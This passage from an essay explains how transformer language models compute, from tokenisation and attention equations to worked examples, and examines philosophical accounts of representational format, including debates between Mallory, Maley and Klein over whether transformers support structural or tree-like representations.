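# Formats of internal representation in transformer language models

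## How a transformer holds information, and what a format is

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. A neural network is, in effect, a long series of arithmetic operations whose constants are set by training on examples, not by a programmer. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), a paper on machine translation, introduced the transformer design, which nearly all large language models still use.

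Information passes through several forms between the text and the prediction. A word enters as a number in a list. It then becomes a vector, an ordered row of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow or a point in a space of many dimensions. The model then compares vectors from different places in the text. Philosophers of cognitive science call the form of a representation its *format*, as opposed to what the representation is about. Formats matter to anyone who wants to find out what a model has picked up from a text. A researcher who searches single numbers for information that lies in a combination of numbers will miss it. A researcher can just as easily find a neat pattern in the numbers that plays no part in the model's predictions.

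### From text to prediction

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) uses the fragment "The keys to the cabinet" to explain how researchers test a model's grammar. A competent model should give "are" a higher probability than "is", even though the nearest noun is singular.

A small program called the tokeniser splits the text into tokens (the words, word pieces or characters that the model treats as single units) and looks up each token's number in a fixed vocabulary. Suppose that every word here is one token, and that the numbers are 14, 5201, 7, 3 and 88. These numbers are invented, but real ones look just as haphazard, and "The" and "the" usually have different numbers. The number 5201 is an arbitrary label for "keys". An engineer could renumber the whole vocabulary, reorder the rows of the model's lookup table and relabel the outputs to match, and the model would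 make exactly the same predictions.

That lookup table holds one vector per token, the token's embedding. At each position in the text, the embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector that every layer of the network reads and adds to. In OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, the residual stream has 2,880 dimensions (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025) and the vocabulary has 201,088 tokens (*Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode*, 2026), so the embedding table holds about 579 million numbers.

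Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron, which processes each position separately. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers have often analyzed, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each, according to *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024). The larger gpt-oss model has 36 layers, according to *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026), and 64 heads in each.

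An attention head compares positions and copies information from some of them to others. It multiplies the residual stream at each position by each of three matrices to get three shorter vectors, the query, the key and the value. The head then computes the dot product of the query at "cabinet" and the key at "keys" by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The higher this score, the more of the value at "keys" the head copies to "cabinet".

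To turn scores into weights, the head first divides each score by the square root of the number of entries in a key vector, since longer vectors tend to give larger dot products. It then applies the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so that the weights are positive and add up to one. A causal mask leaves out every later position, so "keys" can draw on "The" but not on "cabinet". In gpt-oss, every other layer also leaves out everything further back than the most recent 128 tokens. The resulting table of weights is called the attention pattern. For five tokens it has 15 entries per head, or 34,560 across the 2,304 heads of the larger gpt-oss model.

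An attention head at "cabinet" might give most of its weight to "keys" and copy over the information that the subject is plural. Real models may well divide that job among several heads.

Attention scores are computed from the vectors alone, so the model needs separate information about word order. GPT-2 learns a vector for each position and adds it to the embedding. Many newer models, including the two in *Breakdown of Autoregressive Multi-Step Reasoning Under Concentrated vs. Diffuse Attention Head Dropout* (2026), instead use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by angles that grow with position. The rotations affect the dot product of a query and key only through the difference between their angles, which depends on the distance between the two tokens. Rotary embeddings therefore apply position only when queries and keys are compared, without adding a position vector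 to the residual stream.

The multilayer perceptron comes after attention. It multiplies the residual stream at one position by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number (for example, one that turns negative numbers to zero), and multiplies by another matrix to get back to the original size. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the "neurons". *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) follows earlier work in interpreting this as a memory. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the residual stream and adds its own vector in proportion to its response. The larger gpt-oss model has 128 alternative perceptrons, or "experts", in each layer, and a small router picks four of them for each token.

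Finally, the unembedding matrix turns the residual stream at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In GPT-2, the unembedding matrix is the transpose of the embedding table.

The whole computation fits in a few lines. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$, as a row of numbers, $t_i$ for the token there and $p_i$ for the position vector, if the model has one. The starting value is the embedding plus the position vector:

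$$x_i^{0} = W_E[t_i] + p_i$$

In each layer, every head $h$ computes its attention weights over the positions $j$ up to and including $i$, where $d_h$ is the length of the key vectors:

$$a_{ij}^{h} = \operatorname{softmax}_{j \le i}\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q^{h}) \cdot (x_j W_K^{h})}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

The attention block adds the weighted values of all heads, and the perceptron, with its bent function $g$, adds its own output to the result:

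$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i + \sum_{h}\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}^{h}\, x_j W_V^{h} W_O^{h}$$

$$x_i^{\text{new}} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + g(x_i^{\text{mid}} W_{\text{in}})\, W_{\text{out}}$$

After the last layer, the scores for the next token are $x_n W_U$, where $n$ is the last position.

The equations leave out normalisation. Before each block, the model rescales a copy of the residual stream to a standard size, so the block responds to the vector's direction and hardly at all to its length.

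*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a channel through which all layers communicate and which does no processing itself. Each layer adds its output to the stream, where it stays until another layer cancels it. A perceptron typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already added to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one. Most models keep one vector per token, but some recent designs keep several. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (October 2026), for example, includes a comparison with a method that keeps four streams per position.

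Without its layers, a transformer would go straight from embedding to unembedding. Elhage and colleagues call this a zero-layer transformer. The best it can do is learn which token tends to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack". Given "The keys to the cabinet", it would predict the next token from "cabinet" alone.

### One attention step by hand

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and the text has three positions, with the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Suppose also that all the matrices in a single head are identity matrices, which leave a vector unchanged. The queries, keys and values are then the vectors themselves.

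At the third position the query is (1, 1). Its dot product with the first key is 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1, with the second key also 1, and with its own key 2. Dividing by the square root of 2 gives about 0.71, 0.71 and 1.41. Raising *e* to those powers gives 2.03, 2.03 and 4.11, which add up to 8.17, so the weights are about 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. The head then adds up the values in those proportions:

0.25 × (1, 0) + 0.25 × (0, 1) + 0.50 × (1, 1) = (0.75, 0.75)

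That is the vector the head adds to the residual stream, which at the third position moves from (1, 1) to (1.75, 1.75). Doing the same for the other positions fills in the attention pattern:

| Position | Takes from 1 | Takes from 2 | Takes from 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | masked | masked |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | masked |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Swapping the first two vectors would leave the third position's result untouched, which is why the model needs position information.

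Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head takes information from is separable from what it copies, and the example shows this too. The query and key matrices together determine the weights, through what we call the query-key comparison. The value and output matrices together form the output-value map, which determines what the head copies. If we change the output-value map to keep only the first coordinate, the weights stay at 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50, but the added vector becomes (0.75, 0). If we instead leave the output-value map alone and set the query matrix to zero, every score is 0, every weight is a third, and the head adds about (0.67, 0.67).

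Real attention heads use rather little of the information in the residual stream. Each gpt-oss head compares queries and keys of 64 numbers, which it computes from the stream's 2,880, and eight heads share each set of keys and values. The softmax also has an extra learned term in its denominator, so a head's weights on the tokens can add up to less than one, and the head can take almost nothing from any token.

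### Weights and activations

Two quite different sorts of number appear in all this. The matrices are *weights*. Training fixes them, and they are the same whether the model is processing a recipe or a court judgment. The vectors, scores and attention patterns are *activations*. The model computes them afresh for each text and, apart from what it keeps in memory to continue that text, they are gone afterwards. In the worked example the identity matrices were weights, and everything else was an activation. (The terms are a bit treacherous, because people also speak of "attention weights", and those are activations.)

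An embedding is stored as weights, in a row of the embedding table. When the model looks up a token, the numbers in its row become the first activation at that token's position, which the layers then alter. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) distinguishes a static embedding, which is the same for every use of a word, from a contextualised one, which attention has changed using the surrounding text. "Bank" has one row in the table but a different contextualised vector for each text it appears in, and more if one counts every layer.

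Someone who asks "does the model represent that Paris is in France?" could mean either of two things. They could be asking whether the weights hold a lasting disposition, so that the model could use this information when processing a text about Paris. Or they could be asking whether some vector carries the information while the model is processing a particular sentence. Evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

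### Vehicle, content and format

Philosophers distinguish between a representation's *vehicle* and its *content*. The vehicle is the physical or computational item that carries the content, such as ink on paper, a rate of neural firing, or a vector in a residual stream. The content is what the representation is about. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out that interpretability researchers often blur the two when they use the word "feature". They use it both for a component of the model, such as a neuron or a direction, and for a property of the input, such as being about the Golden Gate Bridge. The second usage is more convenient because the word "vehicle" is already available for the first. In this usage, a feature is a property of the input that the model's activations encode.

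Two representations can have the same content and be made of the same material but differ in format, which is how their vehicles are organised, as shown by the operations that can act on them. For example, a subway network can be printed as a diagram with coloured lines or as an alphabetical list of stations, where each entry names the neighbouring stations and the lines that link them. If the two agree on every connection, they have the same content, and both are ink on paper. But planning a trip with the diagram means running a finger along a line, while planning it with the list means looking up a station, then its neighbours, then their neighbours, and keeping notes. The list is better for checking whether a certain station exists.

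The last clause of that definition follows Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani (2023). *The Formats of Cognitive Representation* argues that formats should be defined by what a system can compute with its vehicles. On this view, a format is a *computational profile* made up of inner and outer constraints. The inner constraints are the values that a vehicle can take, and the outer constraints are the limits that one vehicle's value puts on the values of others. The paper responds to philosophers who define formats in other ways. Some go by content, so that a format is analogue if it represents magnitudes. Some go by the vehicles alone, by whether they come in separate types or vary smoothly. Others go by the function that maps vehicles to contents, for example by whether the vehicles resemble what they represent.

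Their analogy is with action figures. On a cheap one, nothing moves. On a better one, an arm may turn but stop only at certain points, or moving one leg may also move the other. The limit on how many positions a limb can take is an inner constraint, and the link between the legs is an outer one.

Only variation that affects the system's processing counts. Voltages in a computer's circuits vary smoothly, but each circuit responds only to whether the voltage it receives falls in one range or the other, so the computation uses just two values. In a transformer, a token number can take any of 201,088 values, but the model only uses it to look up a row. No operation adds two token numbers or compares their size. Residual-stream vectors vary almost smoothly, and the model can add them, multiply them by matrices and take their dot products. Their overall length mostly doesn't count, because normalisation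 removes it before each block processes them, though it still affects how far later additions can turn the vector. Attention weights are subject to an outer constraint. Under ordinary softmax they must add up to one, so a head cannot give more weight to "keys" without giving less to something else.

The test can distinguish between two vectors that are both just rows of numbers if the model's operations treat them differently. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the whole residual stream, rotate the matrices around it to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so the architecture gives no single coordinate of the stream a special role. This fails inside the perceptron, where the bent function acts on each number separately and a rotation would change the result.

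Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani argue that formats explain what a system can do with its information and what it can do easily. They discuss a case from Elisabeth Camp's work on baboons. Female baboons live in a hierarchy of families, with a further ranking inside each family, and they keep track of it well. If a baboon stored the ranking as separate sentences, one change of status would require many revisions. In something like a tree diagram, moving one branch would change all the affected relations at once. The tree also helps explain what baboons cannot do. A full inner language would be so flexible that their more limited performance elsewhere would be hard to explain.

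The two philosophers stress that subway diagrams and trees can mislead as illustrations of format, because people interpret a map, whereas a layer of a network only responds to numbers. Their example is the place cells in a mammal's hippocampus, which fire when the animal is at particular spots. Many scientists speak of a "cognitive map", but neighbouring cells do not stand for neighbouring places. The relevant structure lies in which cells tend to activate which others, and the same system also seems to serve non-spatial tasks. In a later paper, *Frames of Discovery and the Format of Cognitive Representation*, Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani discuss a more consequential mistake. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thought must be built from parts, as sentences are, that this requires a language-like format, and that neural networks mostly lack one. Later work indicates that networks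 can approximate this ability to combine parts without containing anything that resembles a sentence.

The computational view does not fix the number of formats. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani accept that the boundaries between formats are fuzzy and that researchers may draw them finely or coarsely depending on what they want to explain. That seems right to me, given how scientists work, but it means we can't say how many formats a transformer has without first saying what the count is for.

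### Nominal, analogue and structural representation

Formats can be sorted coarsely, but usefully, by how a set of vehicles corresponds to what they stand for. Shea lays out this classification carefully in *Organized Representations Forming a Computationally Useful Processing Structure*, using slightly different labels.

In a *nominal* representation, vehicles stand for things by arbitrary assignment. Serial numbers work this way, and so did Paul Revere's lanterns in the American Revolution. One lantern meant the British army was coming by land, and two meant it was coming by sea. Two lanterns did not mean more of anything than one did, and the meanings could have been swapped as long as everyone knew.

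If Revere had used a brighter lantern for a larger army, the representation would have been *analogue*, meaning that similar or ordered vehicles stand for similar or ordered contents. A bath thermometer that turns redder as the water gets hotter is another example. Shea, who uses the term "organised" instead of "analogue", requires a single rule that covers the whole family of vehicles and makes similar ones stand for similar things, so a coincidental match doesn't count. Such a rule extends to new cases. For example, honeybees signal the distance to nectar by the number of waggles in a dance, and the hive can understand a dance for a distance that no bee has signalled before. Analogue vehicles can also vary in steps, as the second hand of a ticking watch does.

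A representation is *structural* only if relations between vehicles stand for relations between things and the system computes with those relations. On a road map, the gap between two dots stands for the distance between two towns, and a driver who compares gaps is using that relation. The bee dance isn't structural in this sense. Two dances may be similar, but according to Shea no bee compares them, and nothing in the hive depends on how they compare. Place cells plausibly qualify, on Shea's account, because when an animal at rest runs through a possible route, one cell setting off another stands for one place being near another. This fits with the warning about cognitive maps, since a structural representation doesn't have to look like a map.

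Maley's *Structural Representation is Analog Representation* disputes the distinction between analogue and structural representation. It argues that a map is a thermometer with more dimensions, since each preserves an order or structure in the thing it represents. Maley also shows how easily such a match can be contrived. Suppose 0 °C corresponds to a column of 12 cm, 1 °C to 44 cm and 2 °C to 5 cm. One can still define an artificial ordering of heights (12, then 44, then 5) that mirrors the order of the temperatures. Maley therefore requires the match to use real magnitudes, so that a taller column means a higher temperature. Shea's requirement is different: the system must compute with the relation. This is more useful for studying neural networks, because they contain so many relations between vectors that a researcher who keeps looking will always find some that mirror something.

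People have proposed where each kind of representation might be found in a transformer. Token numbers are the obvious candidate for nominal representation. Directions in the space of embeddings and residual-stream vectors are the usual candidate for analogue representation, because nearby vectors are thought to stand for similar things. The query-key comparison is the candidate for structural representation, because a dot product operates on the relation between two vectors. In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory holds that a single model contains all of these kinds.

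These labels depend on training, which determines whether similar vectors stand for similar things. The computational profiles, by contrast, follow from the equations. Even before training, a model can take dot products but cannot add token numbers. An untrained transformer with random embeddings can perform the same operations as a trained one, but its embeddings are arbitrary.

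## What the architecture alone can establish

A transformer's equations determine which operations it can perform, so it should be possible to learn something about its representational formats without training it. Two philosophers have tried this and reached conclusions that look incompatible. Fintan Mallory holds that a language model contains several formats at once, including a relational one that attention makes possible. Colin Klein holds that the residual stream has a format no richer than that of a list. Both infer formats from operations, but they conclude somewhat more than the operations support.

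### Relations that something uses

Mallory's *Representation in LLMs* assigns formats to parts of the model along the lines already described. It classifies some token codes as nominal, directions as analogue, and what attention heads draw from the "distances" between vectors as structural.

The claim about token codes is safe, since consistently renumbering the whole vocabulary changes no prediction. The claim about directions is harder to derive from the equations. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) argues that linear structure must follow because the parts of a transformer communicate through matrices, which are linear. This is right at the output, where the unembedding only takes dot products, so a token's score rises only if the final vector moves along that token's direction. Earlier in the model, though, a softmax or another nonlinear function follows the matrices, so the architecture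 makes directions convenient but doesn't require them. For example, suppose two coordinates can each be 0 or 1, and a feature is present when exactly one of them is 1. No single direction separates (1, 0) and (0, 1) from (0, 0) and (1, 1), yet a multilayer perceptron can compute this feature with two hidden neurons.

A space of vectors also doesn't have to work in an analogue way. Shea describes a network whose later layers divide the space into regions and treat every vector within a region alike. The vectors then serve as symbols, because similarities within a region make no difference. A network could also combine the two formats, with the region representing which individual it has recognised and the position within the region representing that individual's size.

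Mallory is mainly interested in relations. Any two vectors stand in countless relations to each other. For example, one might be longer, the angle between them might be 40 degrees, and their seventh entries might differ by 0.02. Under both Mallory's criterion and Shea's, a relation represents something only if some operation exploits it.

Shea gives the example of two neurons that fire almost in synchrony. Their similarity in timing has no effect unless something downstream detects it. Shea also describes a circuit in which a third neuron fires at the sum of the rates of two others. If each rate stands for a number of objects, the circuit adds numbers, and it can do so because similar rates stand for similar numbers. But whether the first rate is half or double the second makes no difference in itself to the computation. The circuit therefore computes with analogue representations but contains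 no structural representation.

Much of a transformer resembles that circuit. A head and a perceptron each add a vector to the residual stream, and the addition doesn't compare the two vectors. By contrast, the query-key comparison takes vectors from two positions and returns a number that depends on both, which affects how much the head copies.

Mallory contrasts this with a recurrent network, an older design that reads one token at a time and uses each to update a single "hidden state" vector. By the time such a network reaches "cabinet", the information about "keys" has merged with information about the other tokens it has read, and no built-in operation takes the dot product of the two embeddings. That is fair for a plain recurrent network, but I would call it a difference in convenience. The network's nonlinear functions can approximate a product of two numbers in its hidden state, so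 training could in principle build a comparison there. (Engineers were also adding attention to recurrent networks before 2017.) A transformer keeps a separate vector for each position and has the comparison built in for every pair of positions that the mask allows.

### A score is not a distance

The word "distance" is misleading, however. Leaving aside the division by the square root and any position information, the score that a head computes for positions $i$ and $j$ is

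$$s_{ij} = x_i M x_j^{\top}, \qquad M = W_Q W_K^{\top}$$

This is a bilinear form, so doubling either vector doubles the score. Unlike a distance, the score can be negative, can be nonzero between a vector and itself, and can change when the two vectors swap roles. For example, suppose the vectors have two entries, and $M$ has a 1 in its top right corner and zeros elsewhere. The score is then the first entry of the querying vector times the second entry of the other, so it is 1 when (1, 0) queries (0, 1) and 0 when (0, 1) queries (1, 0).

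A higher score means a smaller distance in the special case where $M$ is the identity matrix and all the vectors have the same length. The architecture does not force training to produce this case.

The asymmetry somewhat helps Mallory's case, because many relations in language run one way. For example, distances alone could not show which of two words is the verb and which is its subject.

The equations guarantee that a head performs an operation on pairs of vectors, but only a study of a particular trained head could show whether it uses that operation to represent a relation in the world. Any $M$ is a sum of terms, each of which multiplies one number read from the querying vector by one number read from the other vector. A head with a single term might check whether one position holds a verb and whether the other holds a noun, then multiply the results. Its score depends on both vectors,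 but it detects two separate facts and no relation between these particular words.

### Maley's objection and Mallory's concession

Maley thinks structural representation is just analogue representation, often in more dimensions, as the thermometer and map examples suggested. Maley and Mallory disagree partly about the kind of match that either type of representation would require.

Mallory originally used *partial isomorphism*, a one-to-one match between some of the vehicles and some of the things represented that preserves the relations among them. Maley argues that one-to-one is too strict. Take a thermometer whose column moves in steps of 1 cm between 0 and 100 cm. It has 101 heights for a continuous range of temperatures, so many temperatures must share a height. A *homomorphism* allows this. It requires only that the mapping preserve the order, so that if temperature $a$ is no higher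 than $b$, the height for $a$ is no greater than the height for $b$:

$$a \le b \;\Rightarrow\; m(a) \le m(b)$$

The range of temperatures that share a height gives the thermometer's resolution.

Mallory concedes the point and calls the old requirement, in hindsight, "a very strange condition". But the two philosophers seem to have different cases in mind. In Maley's thermometer example, one vehicle represents several temperatures, while Mallory wants to allow for redundancy, in which several vehicles have the same content. An account of transformers has to allow for redundancy because the model rescales the residual stream before each block, which makes two vectors that differ only in length nearly interchangeable as inputs to the block.

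But Mallory keeps the distinction between analogue and structural representation, because a medium can have extra dimensions without having operations that use them. Mallory separates the number of dimensions in which a medium can vary from the number to which the operations are sensitive, and the two can differ greatly. In gpt-oss, the residual stream has 2,880 dimensions, but an attention head's keys have only 64 entries. If we ignore normalisation, the vector at an attended position could therefore change in at least 2,816 independent directions without affecting that head's scores.

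Maley prefers to keep representations and computations separate. An anemometer, which measures wind speed by counting the turns of a spinning head, may only keep a running average. The Norden bombsight represented wind speed by the angle of a dial and used it in a calculation involving several thousand moving parts. For Maley, both devices use analogue representations of wind speed, regardless of what they compute from them.

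Some of this disagreement is about words, as Maley admits, and in practice the two philosophers ask for much the same evidence. Maley discusses an example from the philosopher Marc Artiga, in which the map-like layout of the visual cortex is a by-product of saving energy during development and plays no role in later processing. Maley agrees that the layout alone would not amount to a representation. Similarly, someone who finds a neat geometrical pattern in a language model still has to find out whether the model uses it.

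The two criteria also differ in substance, because Maley's match must preserve magnitudes and being the subject of a verb doesn't come in degrees. If a head used its scores to link verbs to their subjects, Mallory's criterion could count this as structural representation, while Maley's would probably put it in another class, perhaps with symbols. I think Mallory's criterion is more useful for transformers, because grammatical relations are among the first things anyone would expect attention to pick up.

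### Klein's two invariants

*What do Language Models Model?* (Klein, 2025) starts from how programmers define a data type, which is by specifying what one can do with an item of that type and what is guaranteed to stay the same. Adding an item to a list always changes the list, while adding an item to a set changes nothing if the set already contains it. A picture of a graph may hold the same information as the graph, but it isn't a graph in this sense, because no operation on the picture can add a link and guarantee that both of its ends exist.

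Klein sorts formats into three families: *sublinear* formats, such as sets, have no order; *linear* formats, such as lists, have a single order; and *supralinear* formats, such as trees and graphs, have more structure than a single order. Klein accepts the view from cognitive science, backed by arguments that go back to Noam Chomsky in 1956, that human language processing needs a supralinear format. If transformers can't support one, they don't process language as people do. Klein concludes that they model the text they were trained on, perhaps by tracking the states of a simple abstract machine.

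The case rests on two properties. The first belongs to transformers without a causal mask, in which every position can attend to every other. Write $X$ for the matrix whose rows are the vectors at all positions, $T$ for the transformer, and $P$ for a matrix that shuffles the rows. Without position information,

$$T(PX) = P\,T(X)$$

The proof is short. Perceptrons and normalisation treat each row separately, so it makes no difference whether the shuffle comes before or after them. In an attention head, let $A$ be the table of scores. Shuffling the input rearranges the rows and columns of this table, giving $PAP^{\top}$. Softmax works along each row and ignores the order of the entries, so it rearranges in the same way. The head then multiplies the weights by the shuffled values:

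$$\operatorname{softmax}(PAP^{\top})\,PXW_V = P\operatorname{softmax}(A)\,P^{\top}P\,XW_V = P\operatorname{softmax}(A)\,XW_V$$

The last step works because $P^{\top}P$, a shuffle followed by its reversal, is the identity.

Klein calls this permutation invariance. Strictly speaking it is *equivariance*, because shuffling the input shuffles the output in the same way. Overlooking this difference leads to an error in one of Klein's examples. Suppose such a model continues "cats eat fish and" with "rats". Klein correctly says that it would continue "fish eat cats and" in the same way. But it doesn't follow, as Klein claims, that "and fish cats eat" would also get "rats". The vector that produces "rats" is the one at "and", which now comes first, while the model takes its prediction from the last word, "eat".

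Real models are sensitive to word order. The first GPT, which Klein uses for examples, adds a position vector to each embedding. Klein compares the residual stream to a bag of Scrabble tiles. With position vectors, each tile's place is written on it, so shaking the bag loses no information, but the order is recorded on the tiles and is not part of how the bag is organised. Klein also tested how long the position information stays readable by matching the vectors for one sentence against GPT's position vectors. The best match was correct at all nine positions at the input, but at only three after the first layer. This is weak evidence that the information is lost, since the layer may have kept it in some other form, as Klein acknowledges.

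The second property, which Klein calls *substring invariance*, belongs to transformers with a causal mask, including the GPT models. If $X[n]$ is the first $n$ rows of $X$, then

$$T(X[n]) = T(X)[n]$$

The model computes the same vectors for the first four words of "When lions eat humans they get a bad" as it would if the text stopped at "humans". Klein treats this equality as approximate, reasoning that masked positions keep a tiny weight. It is exact, apart from rounding, in a model that leaves later positions out of the softmax. Engineers rely on this equality whenever a model generates text, since it lets the model store the keys and values of earlier tokens instead of recomputing them for every new token.

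Klein moves from substring invariance to the claim about trees. "Fish" is a verb in "To fish, you need a rod" and a noun in "To fish, you are a giant", but a reader can't tell which until the later words. A parser building a syntax tree would go back and fix the entry for "fish". A masked transformer can't, since the vectors at "fish" are identical in the two sentences. The mask does distinguish earlier words from later ones, so the format is at least linear. Klein argues that it is also at most linear, because later words can't be bound into earlier structure.

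Klein was not entirely happy with this draft when archiving it in August 2025 and asked readers for thoughts, particularly on substring invariance, but stood by the general argument. In *Intro to the Symposium*, Sprevak and Fallon describe Klein's paper for a special issue of *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* as similarly arguing that language models can represent complex structures, but that their internal formats are remarkably simple compared with ours.

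### Does the bag have an order?

Equivariance is weaker evidence for a bag than it looks, because a system that computes with graphs can also have the property that Klein proves. For example, the shortest route through a subway network is the same whatever order the stations are listed in. If the stations are reordered and their connections kept, the answer is reordered to match. A graph data type also has no privileged pairs until someone adds the links, so Klein's point that attention compares every vector with every other, with no privileged pairs, doesn't rule out graphs. In a transformer, the attention weights could serve as these links, connecting some positions strongly and others hardly at all, differently for each text.

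Klein also claims that even masked transformers need position information, because the tokens before a given token affect the result but their order does not. This is true only of a model with one layer. If there is a second layer, order can affect the result, because reordering the earlier tokens changes the vectors that the first layer produces at their positions.

The earlier worked example shows this if we run it for a second layer, again with identity matrices and without position information, perceptrons or normalisation. The two rows below differ only in the order of the first two vectors:

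| Input | Position 1 after layer 1 | Position 2 after layer 1 | Position 3 after layer 1 | Position 3 after layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (0.33, 1.67) | (1.75, 1.75) | (3.36, 3.29) |
| (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) | (0, 2) | (1.67, 0.33) | (1.75, 1.75) | (3.29, 3.36) |

The third position is the same in both rows after one layer but differs after two. In the first layer, the first vector can attend only to itself, while the second can attend to both, so their outputs depend on their order. The second layer passes that difference on to the third position. The difference here is small, but trained weights could enlarge it over the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small. A causal mask and more than one layer are therefore enough to make a model sensitive to order, even without position information in the input vectors.

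Rotary position encoding is a further problem for the bag, because its rotations write nothing on the tiles and bring in position only when a head compares them. For a single pair of coordinates, with $R(\alpha)$ for a rotation by the angle $\alpha$ and $\theta$ for the turn from one position to the next, the score becomes

$$s_{ij} = q_i\,R\big((i-j)\theta\big)\,k_j^{\top}$$

Suppose the query and the key are both (1, 0) and $\theta$ is 30 degrees. Their score is cos 30°, or about 0.87, when they are one place apart, and cos 90°, or zero, when they are three places apart. The score changes only because the distance between their positions does. Real models use many pairs of coordinates, which rotate at different speeds.

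Klein regards the more complex position schemes as different ways of implementing the simple one, and rotary encoding does resemble it in one respect. If each vector keeps its position number when the rows are shuffled, the scores are only rearranged, as before. But the numbers now enter through the comparison, in every layer that uses the encoding, so it hardly matters whether the original position vectors fade from the stream. And if formats are defined by operations and guarantees, as Klein proposes, this operation guarantees that moving a whole passage ten places along leaves every score within it unchanged. The result is something like a list with measurable distances between its items. It is not a tree, so rotary encoding is evidence against the bag but not against Klein's upper limit.

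### A tree in a list

Klein points out a gap in the upper limit. A model could build a tree without changing earlier entries if later positions carried the structure of the whole tree so far. Klein sees no obvious mechanism for this and calls it "a tall order", since every position would need room for arbitrarily complex structures.

A less demanding method is to record each link in a syntax tree at the later of the two words it joins. A tree that links words directly to one another has one fewer link than it has words. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the vector at "keys" would record its link to "The", the vector at "to" its link to "keys", the vector at "cabinet" its links to "to" and the second "the", and the vector at "are" its link to "keys", making five links among six words. No position would hold the whole tree, and no earlier vector would have to change. Attention is a plausible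 way for the model to find the earlier word.

Ambiguity makes this harder. The vector at "fish" can never specify whether the word is a verb, so a later vector, perhaps the one at "need", would have to record that as well. A vector of fixed size can hold only so many such corrections, so the scheme would fail on a sentence that needed too many. But someone who has heard only "To fish" doesn't know whether "fish" is a verb either, so being unable to tell at that point can't be what separates transformers from people.

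Klein extends the upper limit to unmasked transformers, arguing that there is no obvious reason to think they work very differently. This seems to me the weakest step, because the argument against trees depends on later words not affecting earlier vectors, and in an unmasked transformer they do affect them.

A similar dispute arose earlier over whether neural networks could support thoughts built from parts. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani recall that David Chalmers accused Fodor and Pylyshyn of a "lack of imagination" for assuming that only a language-like format would do. The argument from "no obvious mechanism" is open to the same complaint. Klein also accepts that programmers build complex formats out of simple ones, and mentions a widely used Python package that makes graphs out of dictionaries, a format Klein classes as sublinear.

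Such a package guarantees, for instance, that every link has two ends. A transformer's equations offer no such guarantee for trees. Training would have to produce weights that give each word its proper links in sentence after sentence and use those links in later layers. Researchers have used probes to recover approximate syntax trees from trained models, though Klein could answer that this shows what the vectors are about, not how they are organised. The invariants aren't evidence for either reading, because they hold for every setting of the weights, including the random one a model starts with.

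## Tokens and their embeddings: evidence from the vocabulary table

The rows of the embedding table start out random, and training leaves visible patterns in them. Anyone who has a model's weights can inspect the trained rows without running the model on any text. Before training begins, engineers run a program over a large body of text to set the token numbers that index these rows.

### From letters to token numbers

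The tokenizer usually uses a version of byte-pair encoding, a data-compression technique from 1994 that Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted for splitting words in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. The algorithm starts with single characters, then repeatedly counts every pair of neighbouring symbols and merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol. It never merges across a word boundary.

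Suppose the text contains "key" five times, "keys" three times and "they" four times. Two merges go like this:

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | "key" | "keys" | "they" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | k, e, y | k, e, y, s | t, h, e, y |
| 1 | e + y | 12 | k, ey | k, ey, s | t, h, ey |
| 2 | k + ey | 8 | key | key, s | t, h, ey |

The vocabulary now has eight tokens, the six letters plus "ey" and "key". These tokens can also represent a word that never appeared in the text, such as "hey", which becomes "h" and "ey". The procedure forms tokens based only on frequency, so "ey" is a token even though it isn't a meaningful part of "they".

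The engineer chooses the number of merges, which determines the vocabulary size. GPT-2 starts from the 256 possible bytes instead of letters, then adds 50,000 merged tokens and an end-of-text marker, for a total of 50,257 tokens.

### Renumbering the vocabulary

Token numbers often follow the order of the merges. In the example, "ey" would be number 7 and "key" number 8. Common strings tend to merge early, so they tend to get low numbers. The numbers are still nominal, because renumbering the tokens consistently wouldn't change any prediction.

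To prove this, let $\pi$ be any reshuffling of the vocabulary, so that token $t$ gets the new number $\pi(t)$. Move the rows of the embedding table and the columns of the unembedding matrix to match:

$$W_E'[\pi(t)] = W_E[t], \qquad W_U'[\,\cdot\,,\pi(t)] = W_U[\,\cdot\,,t]$$

Looking up a token's new number returns its old vector, so the layers compute the same final vector $x_n$ as before. The score for the new number is $x_n W_U'[\,\cdot\,\pi(t)]$, which equals the old score $x_n W_U[\,\cdot\,t]$.

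Training doesn't make the embeddings depend on the token numbers, either. The table's initial rows are drawn at random, independently of the numbering, so training on renumbered text is like training from a different random start.

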